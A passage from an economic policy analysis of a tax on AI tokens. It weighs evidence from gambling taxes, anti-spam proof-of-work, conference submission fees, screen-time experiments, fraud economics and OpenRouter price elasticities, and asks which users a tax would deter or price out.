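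A paper from the Phoenix Center, an American policy research group, repeated part of the work. It found that VPN searches stayed higher for about 20 weeks, while searches for "free porn" showed no sign of falling back. People may have kept using VPNs after the searches faded, since anyone who has installed one has no need to look for it again. The paper concludes that the laws' effect is doubtful. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended constitutional costs* disputes this, arguing that a main aim of the laws is to stop young children, who are unlikely to install a VPN, from coming across pornography by accident. Biometric Update covers the companies that sell identity checks, but the objection is fair.

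Browsing records avoid most of the problems with searches. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed what individual people did online as 25 states brought in age checks. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws and stayed open. The other 50 were on sites that closed to local visitors, and these hours went three ways:

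- 30 continued on the same sites through a VPN.
- 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 ended.

For every 100 hours of viewing before the law, there were 90 after it. Viewing on sites that ignored the law rose from 50 hours to 60, while viewing on sites that obeyed it fell from 50 to 30. A state tax that caused the same shift would have collected nothing on the 60 hours, because those sites ignore the state's laws, and probably nothing on the other 30, which seemed to come from somewhere else.

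### Why people stay with a licensed site

Most Dutch gamblers have stayed with licensed sites, and British casino revenue kept growing under a 40% tax, probably partly because the tax is hard to see. Gamblers who don't notice a price rise have no reason to look for a cheaper supplier. Uganda's daily social media tax, by contrast, was highly visible to users.

Brand and trust matter too. Gamblers have to trust a company to hold their money and pay their winnings, while illegal companies hide behind opaque foreign firms, which leaves cheated players with nobody to pursue. The browsing records suggest that habit can be strong even when no money is involved. Three-fifths of the hours spent on the closed adult sites continued there, although viewers first had to find a VPN.

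Licensed casinos also have an advantage in taking payments, because customers can use their ordinary banks and governments can press banks and card companies to refuse payments to unlicensed sites. Cryptocurrency makes those refusals easier to get around. Viewers do not pay free adult sites, so refused payments were never a barrier there, which may help explain why half of viewing was already on sites that ignored the law. The Dutch and British figures do not show how much each of these reasons matters.

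Choice within the licensed market also helps. At the end of 2025, 27 licensed companies were operating in the Netherlands, and the average player used 3.2 of them over six months. A player who disliked one company's odds or reached its deposit limit could open an account with another. That weakens the limit, but the new company still checks the exclusion register and the government still collects its 37.8% tax. If the player moves to an illegal site, both the check and the tax are lost.

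Likewise, if a tax led an AI user to leave a supervised service, the government would lose revenue and the user would lose protection. A small tax included in the price of a familiar, convenient service would probably drive few people away, but those who left might be the ones the safeguards were meant for.

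## Which harmful users respond to a price: spam, compulsive use and crime

By Diamond's formula, a token tax does the most good if harmful users cut back more than others. Taxes on drinks, tobacco and gambling are a poor guide to how harmful AI users will respond, because people buy those products for their own consumption. Spammers and fraudsters use AI to make money and will pay any price that leaves a profit. Someone who uses a companion app compulsively earns nothing from it and may respond differently.

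### A computing cost for every email

Spammers seem to be the harmful users most likely to stop when costs rise, since each message earns them a tiny fraction of a cent. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1993) thought email was too cheap to deter junk mail, but they did not want a note to a friend to cost as much as a stamp. They proposed requiring computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle before sending a message, and the recipient's would discard any message that arrived without a solution.

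The puzzle a sender must solve for each message has to be fairly hard to solve, quick to check, and as much work per message for someone who solves a million of them. One candidate is finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a very large prime. For a prime of 1,024 binary digits, that takes at least about a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one. The remainder depends on the text, the time and the recipient's address, so a spammer can't reuse a solution for another recipient. If each puzzle took ten seconds, somebody writing to a friend would hardly notice, but a spammer with one computer would need 116 days to send a million messages.

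Dwork and Naor made exceptions for mail that people want. Recipients could list friends whose messages needed no puzzle. An organisation with a good reason to write to thousands of people, such as a conference announcing its decisions, could pay a fee to have a trusted agent solve the puzzles using a secret shortcut. The fee would be meant to deter junk mail, so the recipients could keep the money.

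In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how long a computer would have to spend solving a puzzle for each email to make spam unprofitable. They put a spammer's costs at no more than a dollar a day per computer, including electricity and the internet connection. Spammers were charging advertisers about 0.005 cents an email, so they broke even at 20,000 emails per computer per day. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would limit a computer to that number.

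But spammers could charge advertisers more. About one in 33,000 spam emails led to a sale, so a seller of fake medicine who made $57 on each sale could pay up to 0.17 cents an email, more than 30 times the going rate. Laurie and Clayton assumed that the price would return to an earlier high of 0.1 cents. At that price, spammers could make a living from 2,000 emails a day per machine, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds per email to stop them, and the most profitable products would still be worth advertising.

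Spammers could also solve the puzzles on hijacked computers, which they already used to send much of their mail. Laurie and Clayton calculated that if spammers controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took almost six minutes to solve for each message.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so there seemed to be some gap between the number of emails ordinary users sent and the number spammers sent. Laurie and Clayton checked this against the records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

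| | Spammers buy their own computers | Spammers use a million hijacked computers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Legitimate senders over the limit, by daily total | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate senders over the limit, by busiest hours | 5% | 13% |

The daily figures in the first column allow for ordinary people having slower computers than spammers. The hourly figures are much worse because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people switch on a computer just before they write an email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email was not workable.

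Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID, an internet industry site. CircleID also describes how the researchers Camp and Liu tried to rescue the idea by combining puzzles with a record of each machine's past behaviour. Most machines on the internet send no mail, and one that suddenly starts is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. With such a record, the system can give suspicious senders harder puzzles, which avoids the weakness of setting the same difficulty for everyone. But it has to identify likely spammers first, and a filter that can do that could block many of them.

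A token tax charges for writing a message, whereas Dwork and Naor wanted to charge for sending one. At the upper limit of Mark Cuban's proposal, 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on a 300-token email would be 0.015 cents. That is three times what spammers charged to send an email in 2004, but less than a tenth of what the seller of fake medicine could afford. If a spammer had AI write one message and sent it to a million people, the tax would still be 0.015 cents in total. The tax would matter more for spam that a model rewrites for each recipient, and for fake reviews and filler articles, because each one is generated separately.

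### A dollar to open an account

A platform can charge for each account instead of each message. In October 2023 X, formerly Twitter, began a trial that charged new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, reply, like or bookmark. Those who did not pay could still read posts and follow accounts. The company told Fortune (2023) that the fee was "not a profit driver" and was meant to reduce spam and bots (accounts run by software). According to Tech.co's *Elon Musk to Charge New X/Twitter Users $1 a Year*, Musk, who owns X, argued that a bot cost "a fraction of a penny" to create, and that having to find a new payment method for every account would also deter scammers.

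A dollar-a-year fee adds more to a spammer's cost per post the sooner the account is closed. If X closes it after ten posts, each post has cost ten cents, far more than most spam earns. If the account lasts for 20,000 posts, each has cost 0.005 cents, the same as a spam email in 2004. A sign-up fee therefore works only if the platform can also find and close bad accounts. Honest users pay the same dollar a year, however much they write.

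The trial charged only new accounts on the browser version of X, according to The Conversation, so users could avoid the fee by using the mobile app or an existing account. X's help page on the terms says the company will share results "soon" but gives no figures, so there is no way to tell whether spam fell or how many genuine newcomers the fee deterred.

### Submission fees against a flood of papers

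AI has also made academic papers easier to produce, and volunteer researchers have to spend time reviewing the weak ones. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) report in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 30,709 submissions in 2026, 42% more than the year before. They estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours, three-quarters of it spent on papers the conference rejected.

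IJCAI, which has run AI conferences since 1969, responded with a fee. Its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charged $100 for each paper submitted to the 2026 conference, but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. For an author whose first paper was exempt, a second paper therefore added $200, because the first lost its waiver, and a third added another $100. Charging mainly prolific authors is close to what Dwork and Naor wanted for email. The rule worked less well for students whose supervisors had signed several papers, since a student's only submission then cost $100 too. All the proceeds were to support the conference's reviewers, and IJCAI offered qualifying reviewers a discount on registration.

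The conference received 6,342 full submissions and accepted 858. Its programme chair, Diego Calvanese, credited the fee policy with helping to limit numbers, according to *IJCAI 2026* (2026) by GI, Germany's computing society. But submissions were still 17% higher than the year before. MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, a listing of academic conferences, gives 5,404 for 2025 and 5,651 for 2024.

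That could still mean the fee worked, since NeurIPS grew by 42% without one. But the comparison is rough. The 2026 total includes tracks that the fee did not cover, and the earlier totals may not. IJCAI also held the 2026 meeting jointly with Europe's main AI conference, which probably brought in extra papers. Comparing how many authors submitted two or more papers before and after the fee would be a much better test.

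Researchers objected to the fee before it took effect. Zachariah (2025), in *The Price of Peer Review?*, argued that a flat charge would widen the gap between well-funded and poorly funded researchers without addressing the reason for the flood of submissions, which is that universities and employers count papers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that a low fee deters nobody and a high one shuts out researchers without a rich institution behind them, a dilemma that applies to almost any usage tax. It proposes instead that people earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submitting.

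### What a submission fee selects

Leading economics journals commonly charge for submissions. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, looked at 500 journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charged, with a median fee of $143. Among the top 50 journals, 34 charged, compared with one of the bottom 50. Fourie models how an author decides whether to pay. Ignoring the time spent waiting for an answer, the author submits if

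p(V − C) ≥ f

Here p is the author's estimate of the chance of acceptance, V is the value of publishing in this journal, C is the value of sending the paper to the next journal down instead, and f is the fee. Suppose the fee is $143 and publishing here is worth $5,000 more than trying the next journal. An author with a careful paper and a 20% chance expects to gain $1,000, so they pay the fee. Someone with a hastily generated paper and a 1% chance expects to gain only $50, so they don't submit. The fee deters the weak paper but not the good one, which is the pattern a government would want from a tax on AI.

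A submission fee deters weak papers only if authors know how weak their papers are, and many do not. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70%, when the real rate was about 25%. If an author expects to gain $500 from submitting a generated paper because they give it a 10% chance of acceptance, a fee below $500 will not deter them. Fourie adds that a fee selects the papers whose authors most want to be published, which need not be the best science. Authors who are deterred may also submit to a journal that charges nothing. The profession's total reviewing work falls only if authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reports.

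Lawford compares fees with quotas, which allow each author a fixed number of submissions. A quota encourages authors to send their best work, and they need to know only how their papers rank against each other, not how good each one is. A fee is more flexible, because an author with an unusually strong year can pay to submit more. But the same fee deters some people more than others. Suppose each author has eight possible papers, reviewers have time for an average of two per author, and half the authors are twice as averse to paying as the other half. In Lawford's model, a fee high enough to cut submissions to that level shuts out the more averse half, while the others send four papers each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the papers reviewed is 0.75 under the fee and 0.83 under the quota, because the authors who still submit under the fee also send some of their weaker papers.

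Quotas have had modest early results and have problems of their own. arXiv, the main site where researchers post papers before review, limited each submitter to two a month from 1 October 2026, after receiving 40,363 submissions in September. It received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The AI conference ICLR will allow each author at most 20 papers in 2027, a limit that fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded the year before. New authors may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this second rule saved only about 4% of reviewers' time. It also lets experienced researchers sell co-authorship, since adding their name to a paper exempts it from the limit. Lawford reports that *California Management Review* introduced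 a fee in September 2026 because its caps were not enough.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Compulsive use is the only one of these harms for which researchers have directly measured the response to a price, though for phones rather than chatbots. In spring 2020, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones for an experiment published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*. They installed an app that recorded participants' screen time. Over 20 days, they offered a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which comes to $2.50 for every hour given up.

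The group paid to use less cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with people who were offered nothing. Its use also stayed lower after the payments ended, by 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes over the three weeks after that. This suggests that using these apps is partly a habit, so a temporary price could have some lasting effect. A second random group could set daily limits on their own apps, with no payment for using less. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, which they had no reason to do unless they thought they spent too long on their phones. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

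The fall in use was large because $2.50 an hour is a high price. Someone who sends a chatbot 30 messages in an hour, with the model rereading the whole conversation each time, would use roughly 160,000 input tokens. Those would cost about 63 cents at the August 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Sol and three cents at Luna's. Even if the model's output doubled the bill, a 10% tax would add about 13 cents an hour on Sol and less than a cent on Luna. Most people who chat for hours would not see even that increase, since they pay a flat subscription or nothing. To get the effect Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found, a government would need to charge several dollars an hour, and the charge would fall on lonely people who get some comfort from the conversation as well as on those who wish they could stop.

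There is less evidence on AI companions. In a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people in 2025, those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. In late 2025, Character.AI, a popular companion app, tried limits instead of prices. It capped open-ended chats for users under 18 at two hours a day, then ended them. Unlike a fee, a time limit is no harder on poor teenagers than on rich ones, but teenagers can move to another app when their time runs out.

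### What a tax adds to the cost of a crime

Criminals use AI for much the same tasks as everyone else. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers mostly used its Gemini models for research, fixing code and writing or translating text. In August 2025 Anthropic described an offender who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. If the offender spent $5,000 on tokens, which is a guess, a 10% tax would have added $500, or 0.1% of a $500,000 ransom.

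Extortion on that scale is extreme, so a small fraud is a fairer test. Suppose a scammer sends 100,000 messages and, at the response rate Laurie and Clayton used for spam, three people lose $1,000 each. The scammer spends $1,000 on things other than AI. Each message takes 500 tokens, including the instructions to the model. Tokens cost $10 per million on a strong model and $1 per million on a cheap one. All these numbers except the response rate are invented.

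| How the scammer uses AI | Cost of tokens | 10% tax | Profit without the tax | Profit with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model writes every message | $500 | $50 | $1,500 | $1,450 |
| Cheap model writes every message | $50 | $5 | $1,950 | $1,945 |
| Strong model writes one message for everybody | half a cent | almost nothing | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The tax would have to reach 300% to wipe out the profit in the first row, and the scammer would switch to the cheap model well before that. Conversations with people who reply would use more tokens, but few people reply. A tax would stop only scams that are barely profitable. The email calculations suggest that some spam might be, but a fraud that takes $1,000 from each victim is not.

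Honest users have no scam profits to cover the tax. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. Someone checking whether a suspicious email is genuine would pay the same rate per token as the scammer who used AI to write it, but has much less to gain from using the AI.

Closing accounts can cost the scammer more than a tax does. If the AI company shuts each account after 10,000 messages and a new one costs $20, the campaign needs ten accounts, which cost $200, or four times the tax in the first row. Honest customers pay nothing extra unless the company closes their accounts by mistake. As with X's dollar, a small sign-up charge would do more against such a scammer than a tax on each token, provided the company looks for misuse.

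Some offenders use stolen accounts, so the account's owner pays the bill and the tax, much as spammers would have used other people's hijacked computers to solve their puzzles. Others run open-weight models and so avoid both the tax and the account closures.

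## How AI users respond to price, and who would be priced out

A scammer with a large profit margin can ignore a 10% tax. Most people who pay for AI gain less from it, and many can easily go elsewhere. The best evidence on how they respond to price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models through one account. Developers there can switch models by changing one line of code, and OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles.

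Its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups. Large companies with negotiated contracts and people who chat with ChatGPT on a subscription do not buy there. Its customers probably respond to price more than other AI users.

### The same model from different sellers

Better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers, so a simple comparison of prices and use makes price look almost irrelevant. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided this problem by looking at open-weight models. Any company with enough computers can host such a model and sell access to it. Some models have more than 20 sellers, and their prices differ widely even though the model is the same. Demirer and colleagues compared prices and use day by day:

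log Q_imt = β·log P_imt + X_imt + γ_mt + δ_im + ε_imt

Q_imt is the number of tokens that seller i handled with model m on day t, and P_imt is the price. X_imt is the seller's speed, delay and limit on request length. γ_mt removes anything that changed demand for the whole model that day, δ_im removes a seller's lasting advantages, and ε_imt is the remaining variation.

The estimated price elasticity (β) was −1.11, with a margin of error from about −0.7 to −1.5. At that estimate, a seller that raises its price for a model by 10% loses about 10% of its usage for that model. Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which often chooses the seller for customers and takes price into account.

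Demirer and colleagues expect developers to respond much less to a price rise across the whole market than to one by a single seller. A developer who leaves one seller can usually buy the same model from another. If every seller raised its price, the developer would have to change models, use fewer tokens or stop using AI to avoid paying more.

### Why some studies find almost no response

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, plots each model's average cost against its total use. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, a price elasticity below 0.1. But the models were very different products. GPT-4 cost about $34 per million tokens and Alibaba's small Qwen 2 7B cost five cents, yet GPT-4 handled about four times as many tokens because it could do things the small model could not.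 The study did not adjust for quality or try to establish cause and effect.

Even in the data Demirer and colleagues used, the elasticity was only 0.55 before they adjusted for differences between models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared different models using weekly data from February 2024 to May 2026. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 after adjusting for the models' scores on standard tests. They think the true figure may be higher, since expensive models may have advantages that the tests miss.

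Pricing theory gives another reason to think so. If demand for a company's model had an elasticity of 0.7, the company could raise its price by 10%, lose only about 6% of its sales and earn more while serving fewer tokens. A company seeking the highest profit would therefore raise its price. Either customers respond more than the estimate suggests, or companies keep prices low for another reason, such as to win customers early.

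The same estimates suggest that developers care much more about capability than price. A model that scores one standard deviation higher than another gets about 15 times the use at the same price. The average model in use improves by roughly one standard deviation a year, so a seller that fell about nine days behind would lose as many customers as if it had raised its price by 10%. A developer might well pay the tax to keep using a better model.

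### Discounts of 60% and 90%

Price changes are more informative when they affect some models but not others. In July 2026 OpenAI launched three models on the same day: the powerful GPT-5.6 Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheap Luna. It offered Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July it also cut Luna's list price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). From then until the offer ended, OpenRouter's customers paid about 10 cents per million input tokens for Luna, 90% less than at launch, and $1 for Terra, 60% less.

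Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna 13.8-fold, compared with the weeks before the offer, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Use of Sol, which had no discount, rose by 11%. The implied elasticities are:

- Terra: ln 5.6 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.9
- Luna: ln 13.8 / ln 10 ≈ 1.1

One model became 2.5 times cheaper and the other 10 times cheaper. The discount was only 50% for the first three days, so the average price cut was a little smaller, and accounting for this raises the estimates to about 2.0 and 1.3.

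These figures probably overstate how much a permanent price change would affect use. Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the offer began, and use of a new model often grows in its first weeks whatever the price. Sol's slow growth makes this explanation less likely, but Sol may appeal to different customers. The offer also applied only on OpenRouter, so some of the extra tokens may have come from developers who would otherwise have bought directly from OpenAI.

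Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three-quarters of that gain (5.3 of 7.1 percentage points) came from rival companies, and the rest came from other OpenAI models. This seems to differ from the effect of releasing a better model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes work by Fradkin and others showing that demand for new models rarely comes from users of another company's models.

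The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Most rivals' token counts still rose during the discount, so they lost share partly because new work went to Terra and Luna, not only because existing customers switched. OpenRouter's figures do not show how much of the work was new.

When the offer ended, the price of both models doubled, though Luna remained 80% cheaper than at launch. Over the next six days, only about 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used either model during the offer used one again. Yet daily use was 38% higher than the average during the offer, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

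Six days is so short that a customer who needs a model every other week would seem to have left. The average for the offer period also includes its early days, when use may still have been growing. Still, the pattern shows that total token use can hide the loss of small customers, since a few large accounts can replace the tokens of thousands who leave.

### When GPT-5.5 cost twice as much

In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4, with input tokens rising from $2.50 to $5 per million and output tokens from $15 to $30. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, followed OpenRouter customers who switched their main model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Their cost per million tokens rose by 49% to 92%, depending on request length.

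The cost less than doubled mostly because GPT-5.5's answers to requests above 10,000 tokens were 19% to 34% shorter. Its answers to requests of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens were 52% longer, but the cost per token still rose by less than the list price.

These customers accepted a price rise far larger than any of the proposed percentage taxes, but they also got a newer model, whereas a tax raises the price without giving the buyer anything extra. Summerville's figures cover only what the switchers paid. They leave out anyone who stayed with GPT-5.4 or moved to a rival because of the price, so they don't measure how much demand OpenAI lost.

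### A tax on every seller and a tax on some

Elasticities from below 0.1 to about 2 look contradictory, but they answer different questions.

| What customers could choose between | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Models of very different quality (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Open-weight models and their sellers, before adjusting for the model (Demirer and colleagues) | 0.55 |
| Different models, adjusting for test scores (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7 |
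| The same open-weight model from different sellers (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.1 |
| Luna at a discount, or models at full price (OpenRouter) | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Terra at a discount, or models at full price (OpenRouter) | 1.9 to 2.0 |

In every row, a customer who disliked one price could choose another product whose price had not changed. A tax on all AI would remove most of those choices, while a tax on some companies would leave them open. Zhang and colleagues use a standard model of how customers choose between products, and it gives a simple rule for both cases:

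fall in use of taxed products ≈ λ × u × τ

Here λ measures how strongly customers respond to price differences, u is the share of use that escapes the tax, and τ is the tax as a percentage of the price. If the tax applies to one small seller, u is close to 1 and that seller faces the full customer response. If the tax applies to almost everyone, u is close to 0 and few customers switch sellers.

The next table shows the results of the full version of this model for a 10% tax that buyers pay in full, with λ set first to 0.69 (Zhang and colleagues' estimate) and then to 1.9 (roughly what the Terra discount implies).

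| Products that the tax covers | Share of use that escapes | Fall in taxed use, λ = 0.69 | Fall in taxed use, λ = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small seller | 98% | 6% | 16% |
| All closed models, when open-weight models have 69% of use | 69% | 4.5% | 12% |
| All closed models, when open-weight models have 25% of use | 25% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Nearly everything | 10% | 0.7% | 1.9% |

The calculation covers only people who change products. Some people would also use fewer tokens or stop using AI, which would make every figure larger, including those in the last row. No study has measured these effects, because no government has yet raised the price of all AI at once.

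In the second and third rows, all the use that taxed models lose moves to untaxed models. A tax can then raise total harm if the untaxed models have weaker safeguards. An exemption for open-weight models, such as the one Mark Cuban proposed, would therefore matter much more when those models have 69% of use than when they have 25%.

### Why more developers now use open-weight models

Both of those shares come from OpenRouter. In 2025 open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet closed models kept most of the use. Demirer and colleagues describe the open-weight share as consistently below 30%, although their chart shows it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. They suggest that customers choose closed models because tests miss some of what they value, or because they worry about privacy, support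 or an unfamiliar brand. The 2026 journal version, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also puts the price gap at about 90%.

Inertia probably played a part too. More than half of the companies buying models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one. A company that has built its software around one model has to retest everything before switching, which could cost a small user more than a 10% tax would.

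Open-weight models have since become far more popular. According to a CNBC investigation described by Park, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, have had at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter every week since early February 2026, and as much as 46%. Their average over the previous twelve months was 11%. In *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, Tunguz, an investor, quotes the software company Lindy, which switched all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's and said this saved it millions of dollars. Tunguz puts the open-weight share at 69.1% of tokens from the models that OpenRouter names.

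Price alone cannot explain the shift toward open-weight models, since they were already about 90% cheaper than closed models in 2025. They have also improved. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has similar test scores to GPT-5.5 at about a twelfth of the price, according to Fortune (2026). If customers stay with closed models because they are better, a 10% tax on closed models would not make many of them switch. Once the models are about equally good, a small price difference can matter more. OpenAI's price cuts suggest that it takes the competition seriously.

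A fixed tax per token would affect choices most among the cheapest models, which are close in price. In July 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 14 cents per million input tokens, and at the end of that month OpenAI cut Luna to 20 cents. A 10% tax on Luna alone would raise its price to 22 cents. A tax at Cuban's upper limit of 50 cents per million tokens, with his exemption for open-source models, would raise Luna to 70 cents and leave V4 Flash at 14, so a developer would save 80% by switching to V4 Flash.

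People who switch to an open-weight model may still face the tax and the safeguards. Most developers on OpenRouter use open-weight models that run on another company's computers. A government could tax that company, and the company could refuse requests and close accounts, though it may have less reason to do so than the model's maker. The tax cannot reach people who run a model themselves, as the designers of a token tax acknowledged.

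Some of the people a sin tax might be aimed at already use open-weight models, so a tax on closed models would miss them. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-weight use in 2025 was for role-play and storytelling, which includes long conversations with fictional characters. They could not tell how much was compulsive, and much of it was probably harmless.

### Free users and subscribers

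About eleven out of twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, so a tax on tokens or computing would affect them only indirectly, through tighter limits, more advertising or a weaker model.

The type of tax affects how much free users lose. In an example with invented numbers, a company budgets enough for each free user to send 30 messages a day on a model that costs it 20 cents per million tokens to run, and it keeps the same budget after a tax. A 10% tax on its costs would reduce the allowance to 27 messages, while a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would reduce it to about nine.

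Uganda's daily social media tax drove away mainly occasional and poorer users. Tighter daily limits would instead affect heavy users, including some who wish they could stop and some students working through a long assignment, while someone who sends three messages a day would not notice the limits. Heavy users who could afford a subscription could buy one, and the others would have to wait until the next day.

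Subscribers might not see a higher price either. When OpenAI cut the price of Luna and Terra in July, it kept its subscription prices and usage budgets the same but made each request to those models use fewer credits, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The company could pass on a tax in the same way, by making each request use more credits. Subscribers who never reach their limit would then pay nothing extra and have no reason to change, while heavy users would run out sooner.

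AI companies are under pressure to keep prices low, so they might also absorb part of a tax. Axios attributes some of that pressure to cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI would have more reason to absorb the tax if a rival were untaxed. If its main rivals owed the same tax, they could all raise prices together.

### Subscriptions in poorer countries

A standard $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, and a 10% tax would add $24. The share of a person's income this takes depends on the country. The table uses rounded figures for income per person in the United States and India. For Uganda, it uses the 2018 estimate that critics of the country's social media tax used.

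| Country | Income per person, a year | Subscription as a share of income | Extra cost of a 10% tax, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about $85,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| India | about $2,700 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Uganda | $604 | 40% | 4% |

A 10% tax on a $240-a-year chatbot subscription would add $24, which is more than the $18 a year that Uganda charged for daily use of social media. But hardly anyone on an average Ugandan income could afford the subscription even without the tax. The tax would price out people who can only just afford a subscription, such as a freelance translator or a university student in a middle-income country. Many more people already can't afford one and depend on the free tier.

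Cheaper local plans narrow the gap. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, then about $4.60. A year's subscription at that price equals 2% of average annual income. That November OpenAI offered the plan free for a year to people in India who signed up during a promotion. A 10% tax would add 46 cents a month to the paid version and nothing to the free one.

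A fixed tax per token would fall much harder on such plans because it does not adjust for the lower local price. Someone who chats for an hour a day might use about 5 million input tokens a month. At 50 cents per million, the tax would be about $2.50 a month, which is 12.5% of a $20 subscription but more than half the price of the Indian plan. A company that owed this tax might stop selling the Indian plan.

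People who lose a subscription can go back to the free tier, and some companies offer free access to popular open-weight models. These services usually have limits and may provide a weaker model. Someone with a fast computer can also run a model at home, but a person who could not afford $20 a month is less likely to have one.

A government could protect poorer users by exempting cheap plans or a basic monthly allowance. Inflation eroded the value of the exemption in Ghana's electronic transfer levy, which suggests that such a threshold needs regular review. An allowance would also need a way to stop heavy users and spammers from splitting their use across several accounts.

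### A 10% tax beside falling prices

AI prices have fallen so fast that a 10% tax would be small by comparison. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a model with given capabilities falls by 71% a year, which would offset the tax in four weeks. The average price customers pay falls by only 17% a year, because many use the savings to buy better models. At that rate, offsetting the tax would take about six months.

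Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of cheap models halves in about 1.1 years and the price of mid-range models in about 1.6. At those rates, falling prices would cancel out a 10% tax in about eight weeks for cheap models and eleven for mid-range ones. The prices of the most expensive models have not fallen steadily, partly because companies charge more for models that work through a problem at length before answering. People who need the best models would therefore feel the tax for longer than people who use cheap ones.

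Most of the fall in AI prices comes from new models that do more for the same money. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices rarely change after launch, though Luna's was cut by 80%. A developer who cannot easily switch models would pay the full tax for as long as they keep the old one.

Falling prices would hide the effect of a tax without removing it. If the elasticity for all AI use were 0.3, a 10% tax would keep use about 3% below what it would otherwise have been, however fast use was growing. That difference would be almost impossible to see in the totals, and even a much larger one could be hidden by growth. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The effect of Uganda's data duty is hard to see for the same reason, since data use there kept rising quickly after the duty began.

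The effect could also grow with time. Demirer and colleagues point out that companies need time to decide how to use AI, so they may barely react to a price change at first but respond strongly over several years. Attributing all of OpenRouter's growth to cheaper tokens would give a long-run elasticity of almost 3, which is certainly too high because the models also improved, the marketplace won new customers and developers began building software that uses far more tokens per task. Still, estimates based on days or weeks could be too low for a tax that lasts for years.

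Companies may also stop charging by the token before a tax on tokens begins. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference in September 2026 that she wanted to move business customers to paying only for completed work, Fortune reported. A percentage tax on the bill would still apply. A fixed tax per token would still require counting tokens, but customers would no longer see the count or have any direct reason to use fewer tokens.
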